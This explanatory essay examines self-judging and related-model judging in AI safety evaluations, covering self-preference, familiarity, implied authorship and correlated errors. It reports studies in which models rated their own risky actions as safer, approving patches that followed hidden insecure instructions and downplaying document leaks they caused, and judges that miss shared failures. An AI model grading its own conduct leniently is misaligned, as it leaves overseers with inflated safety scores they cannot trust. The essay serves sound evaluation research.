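# Using the same model, or a close relative, as judge in AI safety evaluations

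## What it means for a model to judge itself, and how that changes a safety score

A safety evaluation of a language model estimates how often the model does something harmful, such as deceiving a user, helping with an attack or mishandling a conversation with a person in crisis. Increasingly, a language model reads the output and decides what counts as a failure, a practice researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM is a large language model). The model being evaluated is the target, and the model that scores it is the judge.

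The judge and the model it scores are often related. A developer may score its new model with its previous one, or use a single model in both roles. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes a conflict of interest when a model or a close relative evaluates safety-filtered versions of itself. Even without a motive to favour the target, a judge that learned from the same data may fail to recognise the target's mistakes.

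### How a model-judged evaluation runs

One example is Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in October 2025 and has since handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Each Petri evaluation starts with a scenario, a short paragraph of instructions. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 scenarios, including one that tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) towards a user in a manic episode. A model called the auditor turns the scenario into a conversation. It invents the user, writes standing instructions for the target (the model being tested) and talks to the target for up to 30 turns. Simpler evaluations have no auditor and send the target a fixed list of prompts.

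The judge then receives the transcript along with a rubric, a written description of what to look for and how to score it. Petri's *Scorer* documentation gives a sample rubric for power-seeking that lists resistance to shutdown and requests for more access, with a scale from 1 (none) to 10 (active attempts to acquire power). The judge returns a number for each behaviour on its list, with a justification and quotations from the transcript. In many other evaluations, the judge gives only a yes or no on whether the target failed.

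The last step is to combine the verdicts. For *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic ran each target through 181 scenarios twice, once with each of two auditors, and three judges scored each of the 362 transcripts. Anthropic then averaged the 1,086 scorings for each target. With yes-or-no verdicts, the combined figure is the share of responses that the judge flagged, which readers tend to take for the target's failure rate.

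Models took over from human graders mainly because of the volume of work. Anthropic makes this case for Petri, saying that the number and complexity of possible behaviours far exceed what researchers can test by hand. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark of safety in South Asian languages, eighteen bilingual annotators labelled a 5% sample of 3,000 outputs, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the rest. GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators had a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is decent but leaves a good deal of disagreement. Safety grading is also unpleasant work. The annotators for *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) received content warnings, the right to skip any item, extra pay and access to mental health support.

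People still check some of the judging. In Petri, the judge picks out the most concerning transcripts for them to read. This catches false alarms much better than misses, because reviewers who read only those transcripts never see the failures the judge missed.

### Degrees of overlap

"The model judged itself" can describe quite different arrangements. In the most direct one, a model takes an action and then rates it in the same conversation, as when a coding agent writes a patch and reviews it before anyone merges it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) showed ten models the same actions both as the model's own earlier turn and as text from a user in a new conversation. The models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn, though not in every combination of model and task. In one simulated office task, Claude Opus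 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own previous step. An authorship cue is anything in the prompt that suggests who wrote the text. The cue that mattered here was the text's position in the conversation, while stating outright that the model had written it had little effect.

Judging in a fresh conversation removes that cue, so the judge reads the transcript as it would read anyone else's. But the judge and target still have the same weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine a model's behaviour), so they share everything stored in them, including gaps in knowledge and taste in prose.

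In the next closest relationship, the judge is an earlier version of the target, or one of the two is a fine-tune of the other, made by training the finished model further. More distant still are models of the same family, which come from one developer and share a base model, training data or training methods. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how favouritism changes as the relationship becomes more distant. They trained small student models on answers from two larger teachers, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and then had judges choose between the students' answers. They calculated the percentage by which a student's win rate under the judge related to its teacher exceeded its average win rate under both judges. This averaged 23.6% when the judge was the teacher itself, and was 19% to 22% when the teacher had learned from the judge's outputs. It fell to 8.9% when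 judge and teacher were different models of the same series, and to 2.8% when the judge came from an older series of the family.

I would not apply those percentages to a safety evaluation, because the models date from 2024, the questions were general, and the judges were grading a model trained on a related model's outputs. The effect is in the expected direction, though, which gives some reason to prefer a distantly related judge to a closely related one when no better judge is available.

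Models from unrelated developers overlap least, but they still learn from much of the same public text, and sometimes from text that a rival's model wrote. The evidence conflicts on whether choosing a judge from a different developer makes it much more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models pick the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions more often when they share a developer or base architecture, and also when both are accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models judging which answer people prefer, and found their errors about as correlated across providers as within one. Judging preferences is closer to what a safety judge does, so a different developer is, by itself, weak evidence that the judge is independent.

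### Leniency, self-preference and shared error

Three things can make a judge's score too favorable, and one study contains an example of each. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 3,000 messages in mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. Each model then scored all the messages from 0 to 5 using the same prompt, and a psychologist scored a small subset.

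Leniency is a judge's tendency to score every target more favourably than other judges do. Gemini gave the messages an average of 4.56, GPT 4.05 and Claude 3.67. Since all three scored the same messages, the 0.89 gap between Gemini and Claude comes entirely from the judges.

Self-preference is the extra score a judge gives its own outputs, beyond what their quality and the judge's general leniency explain. Gemini gave its own messages an average of 4.14, while the other two judges gave them 3.16. Keeman and Keeman report the difference, +0.99 before rounding, as a self-preference premium, but much of it is leniency. The published averages imply that Gemini also scored the other models' messages about 0.55 higher than the other judges did, which leaves roughly 0.4 that is specific to its own messages. Even that 0.4 could have another cause, because the other judges rated Gemini's messages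 well below the rest, and a judge that rarely uses the bottom of the scale will overrate weak messages whoever wrote them. GPT and Claude showed no favouritism, as each scored its own messages about 0.12 lower than the other judges did.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a judge that overrates its own output may simply overrate everyone's. A judge can also score harshly overall and still favor itself. In a study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a GPT judge called Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, the harshest self-scoring in the study. It still ranked its own answer above 93.7% of competing answers, and higher than the rest of the panel ranked it.

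A judge can show the same extra favour to a related model's outputs, which is called family preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) isolates this preference by never letting a judge score its own text, and comparing the support a model gets from a judge in its own family with the support it gets from the other judges.

Shared error occurs when judge and target make mistakes on the same items more often than they would if their errors were independent. On empathy, all three of Keeman and Keeman's judges rewarded messages that were warm but empty. In the largest disagreements, the judges gave such messages 4 or 5 and the psychologist gave 1 or 2, although the rubric capped performative warmth at 3. The models had written these messages and then, as judges, failed to penalise the flaw. Comparing how a judge scores its own messages with how it scores others' would not expose this problem, because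 the judge is not favouring its own. The evidence is limited, since the psychologist was a single rater who had helped design the test, but it bears on an assumption behind the whole practice. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, the judge must stay informative when the target is wrong.

### What goes into the number

It helps to think of any evaluation score as a sum:

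score = trait + method + noise

The trait is the target's real tendency to fail. Noise is whatever changes from one run to the next, and more runs average it out. Method is the systematic effect of the evaluators' choice of scenarios, rubric wording and judge. More runs don't remove this effect, so extra verdicts from a lenient judge make the score more precise but don't correct the leniency.

Most method effects are the same for every target. For example, a lenient rubric is lenient toward every model. Overlap between judge and target is harder to deal with because its effect depends on which target is being tested, so it can be mistaken for a difference in the trait.

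With yes-or-no verdicts the damage can be worked out exactly. Let p be the target's true failure rate. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. The flagged rate r is then

r = p·s + (1 − p)·f

The first term counts the failures the judge caught, and the second counts the acceptable outputs it flagged by mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the same relation for the share of correct answers in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They note that the raw share equals the true share at every level of performance only if the judge is perfect.

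In a hypothetical evaluation, the target model fails on 10% of 1,000 prompts, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The judge flags 80 of the 100 failures and 18 of the 900 acceptable responses, for a flagged rate of 9.8%. This is close to the true failure rate only because the 20 missed failures and 18 false alarms nearly offset each other.

Now suppose the judge is scoring its own model, and its sensitivity to that model's failures is only 0.50. It flags 50 failures and the same 18 acceptable responses, so the flagged rate drops to 6.8%. The target appears almost a third safer, although its behaviour has not changed.

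Rare failures are harder still. If the true rate is 1% and the false-alarm rate stays at 2%, the same fall in sensitivity moves the flagged rate only from about 2.8% to 2.5%. Most of the flags are false alarms either way, and hardly anything in the headline figure would alert a reader that the judge now misses half of the real failures. (With human labels for a sample of the responses, one can estimate s and f and correct the flagged rate.)

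A judge's sensitivity varies from target to target, even when the judge is unrelated to them. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark the reasoning of two other models on exam questions with known answers. On engineering questions, it caught 80% of the wrong answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 64% of those from Gemma 3. These were exam errors, not safety failures, but they show why a judge's sensitivity, measured on a convenient set of outputs, may not hold for the target being evaluated.

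A claim that a target is safe depends on the judge's sensitivity, meaning the share of the target's own failures that the judge flags. Much of the research on self-judging instead measures which of two answers a judge prefers, and that preference is not a reliable guide to sensitivity. A judge might favour its own prose when both answers are harmless and still flag every harmful one. It might also show no preference between two answers because both contain a dangerous error that it does not recognise, in which case the study would record the judge as impartial even though its sensitivity to that error is zero. To measure sensitivity directly, an evaluator needs a set of the target's real failures, identified by something other than the judge, and a count of how many the judge flags.

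How much a judge's errors matter depends on what the score is for. If one judge adds half a point to every target's score, the order of the targets and the gaps between them stay the same. With flagged rates, as long as s and f are the same for every target and s is larger than f, the target that fails more often still gets the higher rate, though the gaps shrink. So a lenient judge can still rank models correctly, but its scores can't support a claim like "the model fails on fewer than 7% of prompts", because an absolute rate involves no comparison in which the judge's errors could cancel.

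Self-preference and shared error can also distort how models rank. The illustrative target fails 10% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity to its failures is 0.50. If an unrelated target fails 8% of the time and the same judge's sensitivity to its failures is 0.80, the flagged rates are 6.8% and 8.2%, so the less safe model looks safer. Fiedler found a real reversal on biology questions, driven mostly by false alarms. Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen 2.5, at 76.6% against 71.8%, but Mistral Large, as judge, rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers and only about 1% of Qwen's, which put Qwen ahead by nearly 13 points.

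## Why a judge may favour text from its own model

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for self-preference. A judge may recognise text that it wrote and favour it. It may rate predictable text highly, whoever wrote it, and find its own text easy to predict. Or the prompt may imply that the judge wrote the text, which may lead the judge to grade it more leniently. More than one explanation can be true at once, and the experiments do not separate them cleanly. The cause matters because the fixes differ. For example, hiding who wrote a transcript does not stop a judge from favouring predictable text.

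### Recognising its own text

The case for recognition as a cause comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then compared its own summary of an article with one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary it had written ("Can you tell me which summary you wrote?") and which it preferred. The model could answer only "1" or "2".

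Panickssery and colleagues scored each model by the probability it gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of presentation. Averaging was necessary because Llama 2 changed its choice 89% of the time when the order was reversed, and even GPT-4 did so 25% of the time. A score of 0.5 means the model could not tell the summaries apart or had no preference.

GPT-4 scored 0.67 on XSUM and 0.75 on CNN/DailyMail for recognising its own summaries, and 0.71 and 0.91 for preferring them. The two weaker models scored fairly close to 0.5 on both measures.

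To test whether changing recognition would change preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on the recognition question, using pairs from 500 articles, and tested them on the other 500. After training on CNN/DailyMail, GPT-3.5's recognition score on that collection rose from 0.48 to 0.96. Its preference for its own summaries rose from 0.43 to 0.97, although the training included no preference questions. Some of the effect carried over between collections. After training on XSUM, GPT-3.5 scored 0.74 for recognition and 0.75 for preference on CNN/DailyMail. Llama 2's scores changed less regularly, but across all the fine-tuned models, preference rose roughly linearly with recognition.

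Panickssery and colleagues tested several other explanations for the correlation. To check whether fine-tuning of any kind produces the pattern, they also trained models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and trained others to answer "1" every time or at random. These models fell on the same line as the rest, which the researchers took as a sign that the training procedure had not created the link. They also checked whether the fine-tuned models had begun to write better summaries, which would be easier to recognise and would also deserve to be preferred. Judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries, giving the new ones an average score of 0.46.

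The most direct test used no training. The researchers labelled each summary with its author, then swapped the labels. GPT-4's preference for its own XSUM summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones, so after the swap it favoured the summaries wrongly labelled as its own. The swap had little effect on GPT-4 on CNN/DailyMail (0.94 against 0.89), and no effect on Llama 2 on either dataset.

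The linear relationship between recognition and preference scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two prompts are worded alike and call for the same one-character answer. When GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned to pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary, its recognition score on that dataset fell to 0.17 and its preference score to 0.19. The model probably chose by length whichever question it was asked, since there is no obvious reason why training on length would make it attribute its own summaries to another source. Fine-tuning for recognition could likewise have taught the model one rule for choosing between summaries, which it then applied to both questions.

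Panickssery and colleagues say that their experiments support the causal claim but do not fully establish it, and that they had no independent measure of which summary was better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) added a comparison with equally poor summaries by other models, and the favouritism in this experiment turned negative.

Newer evidence for recognition is mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output they graded. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, the judges wrongly passed failures in code they recognised as their own 1.88 times as often as failures in unrelated models' code. For their own code that they did not recognise, the ratio was 0.72, so they were harsher on it than on unrelated models'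 code. The ratios for recognised and unrecognised outputs were 1.01 and 0.78 on a medical benchmark, and 1.16 and 1.09 on an instruction-following benchmark, so recognition went with little or no extra leniency there. Even the coding result does not show that recognition causes leniency, because a judge that thinks a piece of code is correct may be more inclined both to pass it and to claim it.

Self-preference also appears where recognition seems weak or irrelevant, which is the bigger problem for this explanation. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites work by Davidson and colleagues that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges favoured their own medical answers without being told who wrote them. Telling them slightly reduced the effect, but should have strengthened it if recognition were the cause.

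Models also find it harder to recognise their own text when they read one transcript at a time with nothing to compare it with, as safety judges normally do. When Panickssery and colleagues showed their models single summaries, only GPT-4 could identify authors with any real accuracy, and it tended to deny writing any summary, including its own. Those models are several generations old, and current ones may do better.

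### Familiar text

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It can also do this for text that already exists. At each position, one records the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of the logarithms of these probabilities is the mean per-token log-probability. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more predictable the text was to that model. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on a more intuitive scale:

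perplexity = exp(−mean log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model. In *Who Judges Matters*, responses from a judge's own family had a mean log-probability of −0.69 per token, compared with −1.38 for responses from other families. These correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4, or typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%.

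A model finds its own text predictable because it generated that text from the same probabilities it uses to predict text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) argues that judges reward this predictability. The study used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare responses from two unnamed models. Eight of the models in the data acted as judges, and GPT-4 showed the most self-preference. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its own response, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other model's.

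To look for the cause, Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs of responses by their difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose a given response. Most judges leaned towards the response with lower perplexity, and four of the six they could analyse did so more strongly than people did. The comparison with human votes is needed because predictable prose may simply be clear prose, which people like too.

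They then separated pairs that included the judge's own response from pairs that did not. If judges favoured text because it was their own, they should have chosen it more often than other text of similar perplexity. For four of the six judges, the two sets of results looked much the same. On this account, a judge can show self-preference without recognising its own text, because it favours text it finds predictable, and its own text tends to be predictable to it.

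A preference for predictable text could also explain family preference. A sibling model trained on similar data will write text that is easy for the judge to predict, even if the judge cannot identify the author. *Who Judges Matters* offers some support for this. Adjusting for predictability reduced its measure of family preference by 61%, but the study does not settle whether predictability is the cause.

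Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so their analysis of what causes the bias omits the judge with the largest bias. They later added several Llama models and found that these also favoured predictable text. But the dataset contained no human votes on those models' own responses, so this finding provides little evidence about self-preference.

Wataoka and colleagues think that GPT-4 may reward answers that follow the policies it has itself learned. In their example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked to list blue items. GPT-3.5 gave only a list, while GPT-4 gave a list after a disclaimer that it could not see the user's surroundings. The human voter preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 as judge preferred the answer with the disclaimer. This could be a problem in a safety evaluation, because a judge that has learned to attach warnings to risky answers might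 treat the same warnings in a target's output as a sign that the output is safe.

If judges favour their own text because it is familiar, the bias should disappear when the texts being compared are equally familiar. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested this by sorting outputs into quarters according to how predictable the judge found them. Within the most predictable quarter, judges still wrongly passed their own failing code 1.48 times as often as unrelated models' failing code. The ratio was 1.03 on the medical benchmark and 0.94 on instruction following. Familiarity therefore does not seem to explain all of the favouritism on code, though little favouritism remained on the other two. However, a quarter is a broad group, so a judge's own code may still have been more predictable than the other code in it.

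In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in wording by having models select ready-made sentences instead of writing text. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a pool of 200 sentences, and did this 30 times. Every model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Each model's choices were consistent enough that a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

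Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than those of other models. Most of this difference had causes other than self-preference. For example, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than others', but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the remaining self-preference averaged 0.003 points.

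They conclude that familiarity is not an important cause in this setting, since a judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. That conclusion seems too strong. They inferred familiarity from what the models tended to select, whereas Wataoka and colleagues measured how predictable the wording was. Because every model drew on the same 200 sentences, the setup removed much of what makes a model's prose predictable to itself. The result is equally consistent with wording accounting for most of the bias.

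### Implied authorship

The main evidence for implied authorship comes from Khullar and colleagues, who found that models tend to rate an action as safer when it appears in their own earlier turn than when it appears in a new conversation (the baseline). They also tested a same-turn format, in which the model produced an action and rated it within one message. Because the judge rates the same action in each format, the action's quality and style cannot explain a difference in the ratings.

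The main experiments covered coding and computer use. In one, models wrote patches for real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark and rated whether each was correct, which the researchers checked using the software's own tests. In another, the researchers hid comments in the code that encouraged insecure practices, kept the patches that followed them, and asked the models how risky each patch was and whether to approve it. The computer-use experiments included the simulated office mentioned earlier and 200 prewritten situations, half of them phishing or scam emails. Simpler tests used ethical dilemmas and multiple-choice questions.

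The shifts were sometimes large. In one coding setting, when the format implied that a patch was the model's own, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed the hidden instructions. An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, found that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after being made to click it than when they judged the click in isolation. Extreme reversals towards leniency were five to ten times as common as reversals towards harshness.

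For the SWE-bench patches, the researchers could also check whether the ratings still separated working patches from broken ones. They used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so uniform leniency does not affect it.

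The judge's AUROC on its own patches was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Given one working and one broken patch, it therefore ranked about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a new conversation, and about 11 in 100 when it had just written the code. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, so a developer who blocks patches below a fixed rating would let more broken code through. The paper's text and figure caption disagree about whether the judge was GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. I would treat the numbers as one clear example of the effect, not as its typical size.

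When the code in the same positions came from another model, AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both formats. A developer who tested the judge only on prewritten examples would therefore have missed the problem. When nothing in the prompt implied authorship, the judge's baseline ratings were mostly the same for its own code and another model's. This result does not hold for all judges, because the LiveCodeBench judges favoured their own code without such a cue.

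More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating risky code, and found no consistent effect. Results for ordinary self-preference, without the cue, are mixed. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that judges were less likely to favour their own wrong answers when they reasoned at length before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped in some cases, but that Qwen models seemed to become more biased.

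Stating authorship outright had little effect in a test with insecure patches. Khullar and colleagues told a judge that a patch was its own, told it that another model had written the patch, or said nothing about authorship. The judge's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Chae and colleagues seem to contradict this. They found that the label "your own selection" raised scores by 0.43 points compared with "another language model", whoever had really made the selection.

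The two findings are closer than they look. On a scale of 1 to 7, 0.43 points is about 7% of the six-point range, while half a point out of ten is 5%. Chae and colleagues also tried the labels on research proposals, where "your own" raised the overall score by only about 0.2 on a scale of 1 to 10 and lowered the feasibility score. A stated label seems to have a small effect that depends on what the judge is rating.

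Khullar and colleagues argue that format alone doesn't explain their results. A model might interpret a request for a rating differently halfway through a conversation than at the start, but that should affect its ratings of anyone's code, and the leniency often vanished when another model had written the code. This is a good argument, but it also limits their own explanation. If position alone implied authorship, another model's code in that position should have benefited too. Something about the text must also matter, so recognition or familiarity may be part of the explanation.

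The authorship cue does not always make judges more lenient. Khullar and colleagues gave ten models essays that the models had not written, and seven rated the essays as more harmful when the format implied that they were the author. Gemma 3 27B's ratings shifted 2.42 points towards more harmful. Models did become more lenient in the prewritten computer-use situations, even though the actions were not theirs. The experiments were short and simple, and it is unclear how the cue would affect judgements in an agent's long working session.

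### What each cause predicts

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when an evaluator changes the prompt, the wording or the judge.

| Change | If the cause is recognition | If the cause is familiarity | If the cause is implied authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the text from the judge's own turn to a new conversation | Bias remains if the judge can still identify the text | Bias remains | Bias mostly disappears |
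| Say that another model wrote the text | Bias shrinks if the judge believes the label | No change | Bias shrinks if the label outweighs the text's position |
| Reword the judge's own text in an unfamiliar style | Bias shrinks | Bias shrinks | No change if position alone matters |
| Use a related model as judge | Bias shrinks if the relative cannot identify the text | Bias remains, perhaps weaker | Bias shrinks if the judge must also have written the text |

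Moving the text to a new conversation is the most informative of these changes, because it should remove most of the bias only if implied authorship is the cause. Rewording is less informative, because a judge might recognise its own text by how predictable it is.

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025), five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each model then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. Among cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, recognising that answer as its own and preferring it had a correlation of 0.63. Replacing just two words of the judge's answer with synonyms reduced both. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so lower text quality was probably not the main reason for the reduction.

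Mahbub and Feng then had the judge rewrite its competitor's answer in its own words, so that both answers had the judge's style. Recognition by style and familiarity with the wording should each then have favoured the judge's own answer less. Instead, self-preference increased, and the judge correctly identified its own answer more often. Once the styles matched, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with. This may also explain part of the correlation, since a judge asked which answer it wrote can do well by picking the one it believes.

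A judge that shares the target's mistaken belief can approve the mistake even when it appears in a new conversation, in unfamiliar wording and under another model's name. None of the three explanations covers this kind of agreement, and it is the hardest to remove by editing the prompt.

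## Why judge and target can miss the same failures

Even an impartial judge can approve a harmful answer if the judge and target make the same mistake. Suppose the target wrongly tells a user that two medicines are safe to take together. If the judge learned the same error in training, it will approve the answer.

The mistake can also be about what counts as good behaviour. For example, Keeman and Keeman's judges rewarded warm but empty messages. A detailed rubric helps only if it covers the relevant point and the judge follows it.

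A judge relies much less on its own knowledge when it has a correct answer to compare against, but safety evaluations often have no such answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit, and that averaging several judges cannot remove an error they all share.

Judges also miss errors they probably know enough to catch. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, describes a small model that had to add up the pictures drawn by three children. It correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge nearly five times its size accepted the solution. The judge could presumably add three small numbers, but every earlier step was right and the working read well.

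### The arithmetic of shared misses

Take two checkers that each miss 20% of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of failures. If they tend to miss the same ones, the figure is higher, and the correlation between their misses determines how much higher. To calculate the correlation, write 1 for each miss and 0 for each catch, and correlate the two checkers' columns of numbers. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checkers always miss together. When both checkers have the same miss rate q and their misses have correlation ρ,

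share missed by both = q² + ρ·q·(1 − q)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the covariance of the two columns, which equals the correlation times the variance q(1 − q). With q = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the sum is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, so the checkers both miss the same 12% of failures, three times as many as if they were independent. The second checker catches only 40% of the failures that the first one missed, whereas an independent checker would catch 80%.

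The same calculation works for a judge and a target. Suppose that each would get 10% of a set of true-or-false questions about safe practice wrong. If their errors were independent, the judge would catch 90% of the target's mistakes. If their errors correlate at 0.5, both models are wrong on 5.5% of the questions, so the judge misses 55% of the target's mistakes and its sensitivity is 0.45. The judge still answers 90% of the questions correctly, so its general accuracy doesn't show how many of the target's mistakes it misses.

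When a question has more than two possible answers, the judge and target can choose different wrong answers, and the judge will still mark the target's answer wrong. The judge misses the error when both make the same mistake, so researchers need to measure how often that happens.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. It uses answers from 71 models on HELM, a Stanford benchmark, and from 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Averaged across pairs of models, the rate was 0.60 on HELM, where picking wrong options at random would give 0.33. On the Hugging Face leaderboard it was 0.42, against 0.13 at random.

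Sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models agreed on their errors by 0.066 on the Hugging Face leaderboard and by 0.022 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture raised it by 0.076 on Hugging Face, but the researchers often lacked that information for HELM. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. On HELM, the published coefficients imply that the rate for two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy is about 0.135 higher than for two average models, roughly six times the effect of a shared developer. On Hugging Face, the difference is about 0.05. Some of this effect may come from faulty answer keys, since two models that both answer a mislabelled question correctly appear to share an error.

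A few pairs of models almost always chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 did so on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both missed, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

To test how this affects an evaluation, the researchers used one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. This method tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially its relatives, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers counted as wrong whenever the judge had erred. Favouritism cannot explain these errors, because the answers were compared mechanically and no judge read any text.

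Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied judges that do read answers. They first needed a measure of similarity that would not rise merely because two models are both usually right. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), is

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from its own output probabilities, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies as these two would reach if each spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, if both models give the correct option an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 for the correct option plus 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3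 for the wrong ones, or 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.76, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 hard exam questions, both as multiple choice and as open questions. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the open answers right or wrong from their own knowledge. The correlation between a model's similarity to a judge and its score from that judge averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble capable judges and also deserve higher scores. Controlling for accuracy left correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only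 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after recruiters' tendency to favour candidates like themselves. But a judge with no such tendency would produce the same pattern if it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same answers. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, and the researchers say they have shown only a correlation.

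One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so question difficulty does not seem to be the main reason.

Those models are old now, but the 2026 evidence is similar. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, when one such judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Five smaller open-weight judges were right on only 66%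 of the pairs, but their errors were less correlated, at 0.20. The researchers did not identify the cause. Adjusting for how hard the open-weight judges found each pair barely changed the correlation among the frontier judges' errors.

Better judges make fewer errors, but they may share a larger proportion of the errors they do make. A panel of three judges can then provide little more evidence than a single judge.

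### Reading the model's internals, or using a different kind of judge

An evaluator could try to avoid shared errors by using the judge's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes text, instead of its verdict. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from these activations whether a claim is true. If two models reach the same wrong verdict through different internal computations, their probes might err on different claims.

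*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* measured how often two models accept the same false claim. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models from five families the same claims from five datasets, and compared the models' yes-or-no outputs with the outputs of probes trained on their activations. After they adjusted the models' outputs to be "true" as often as the probes' outputs, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims, compared with 9.1% for pairs of probes.

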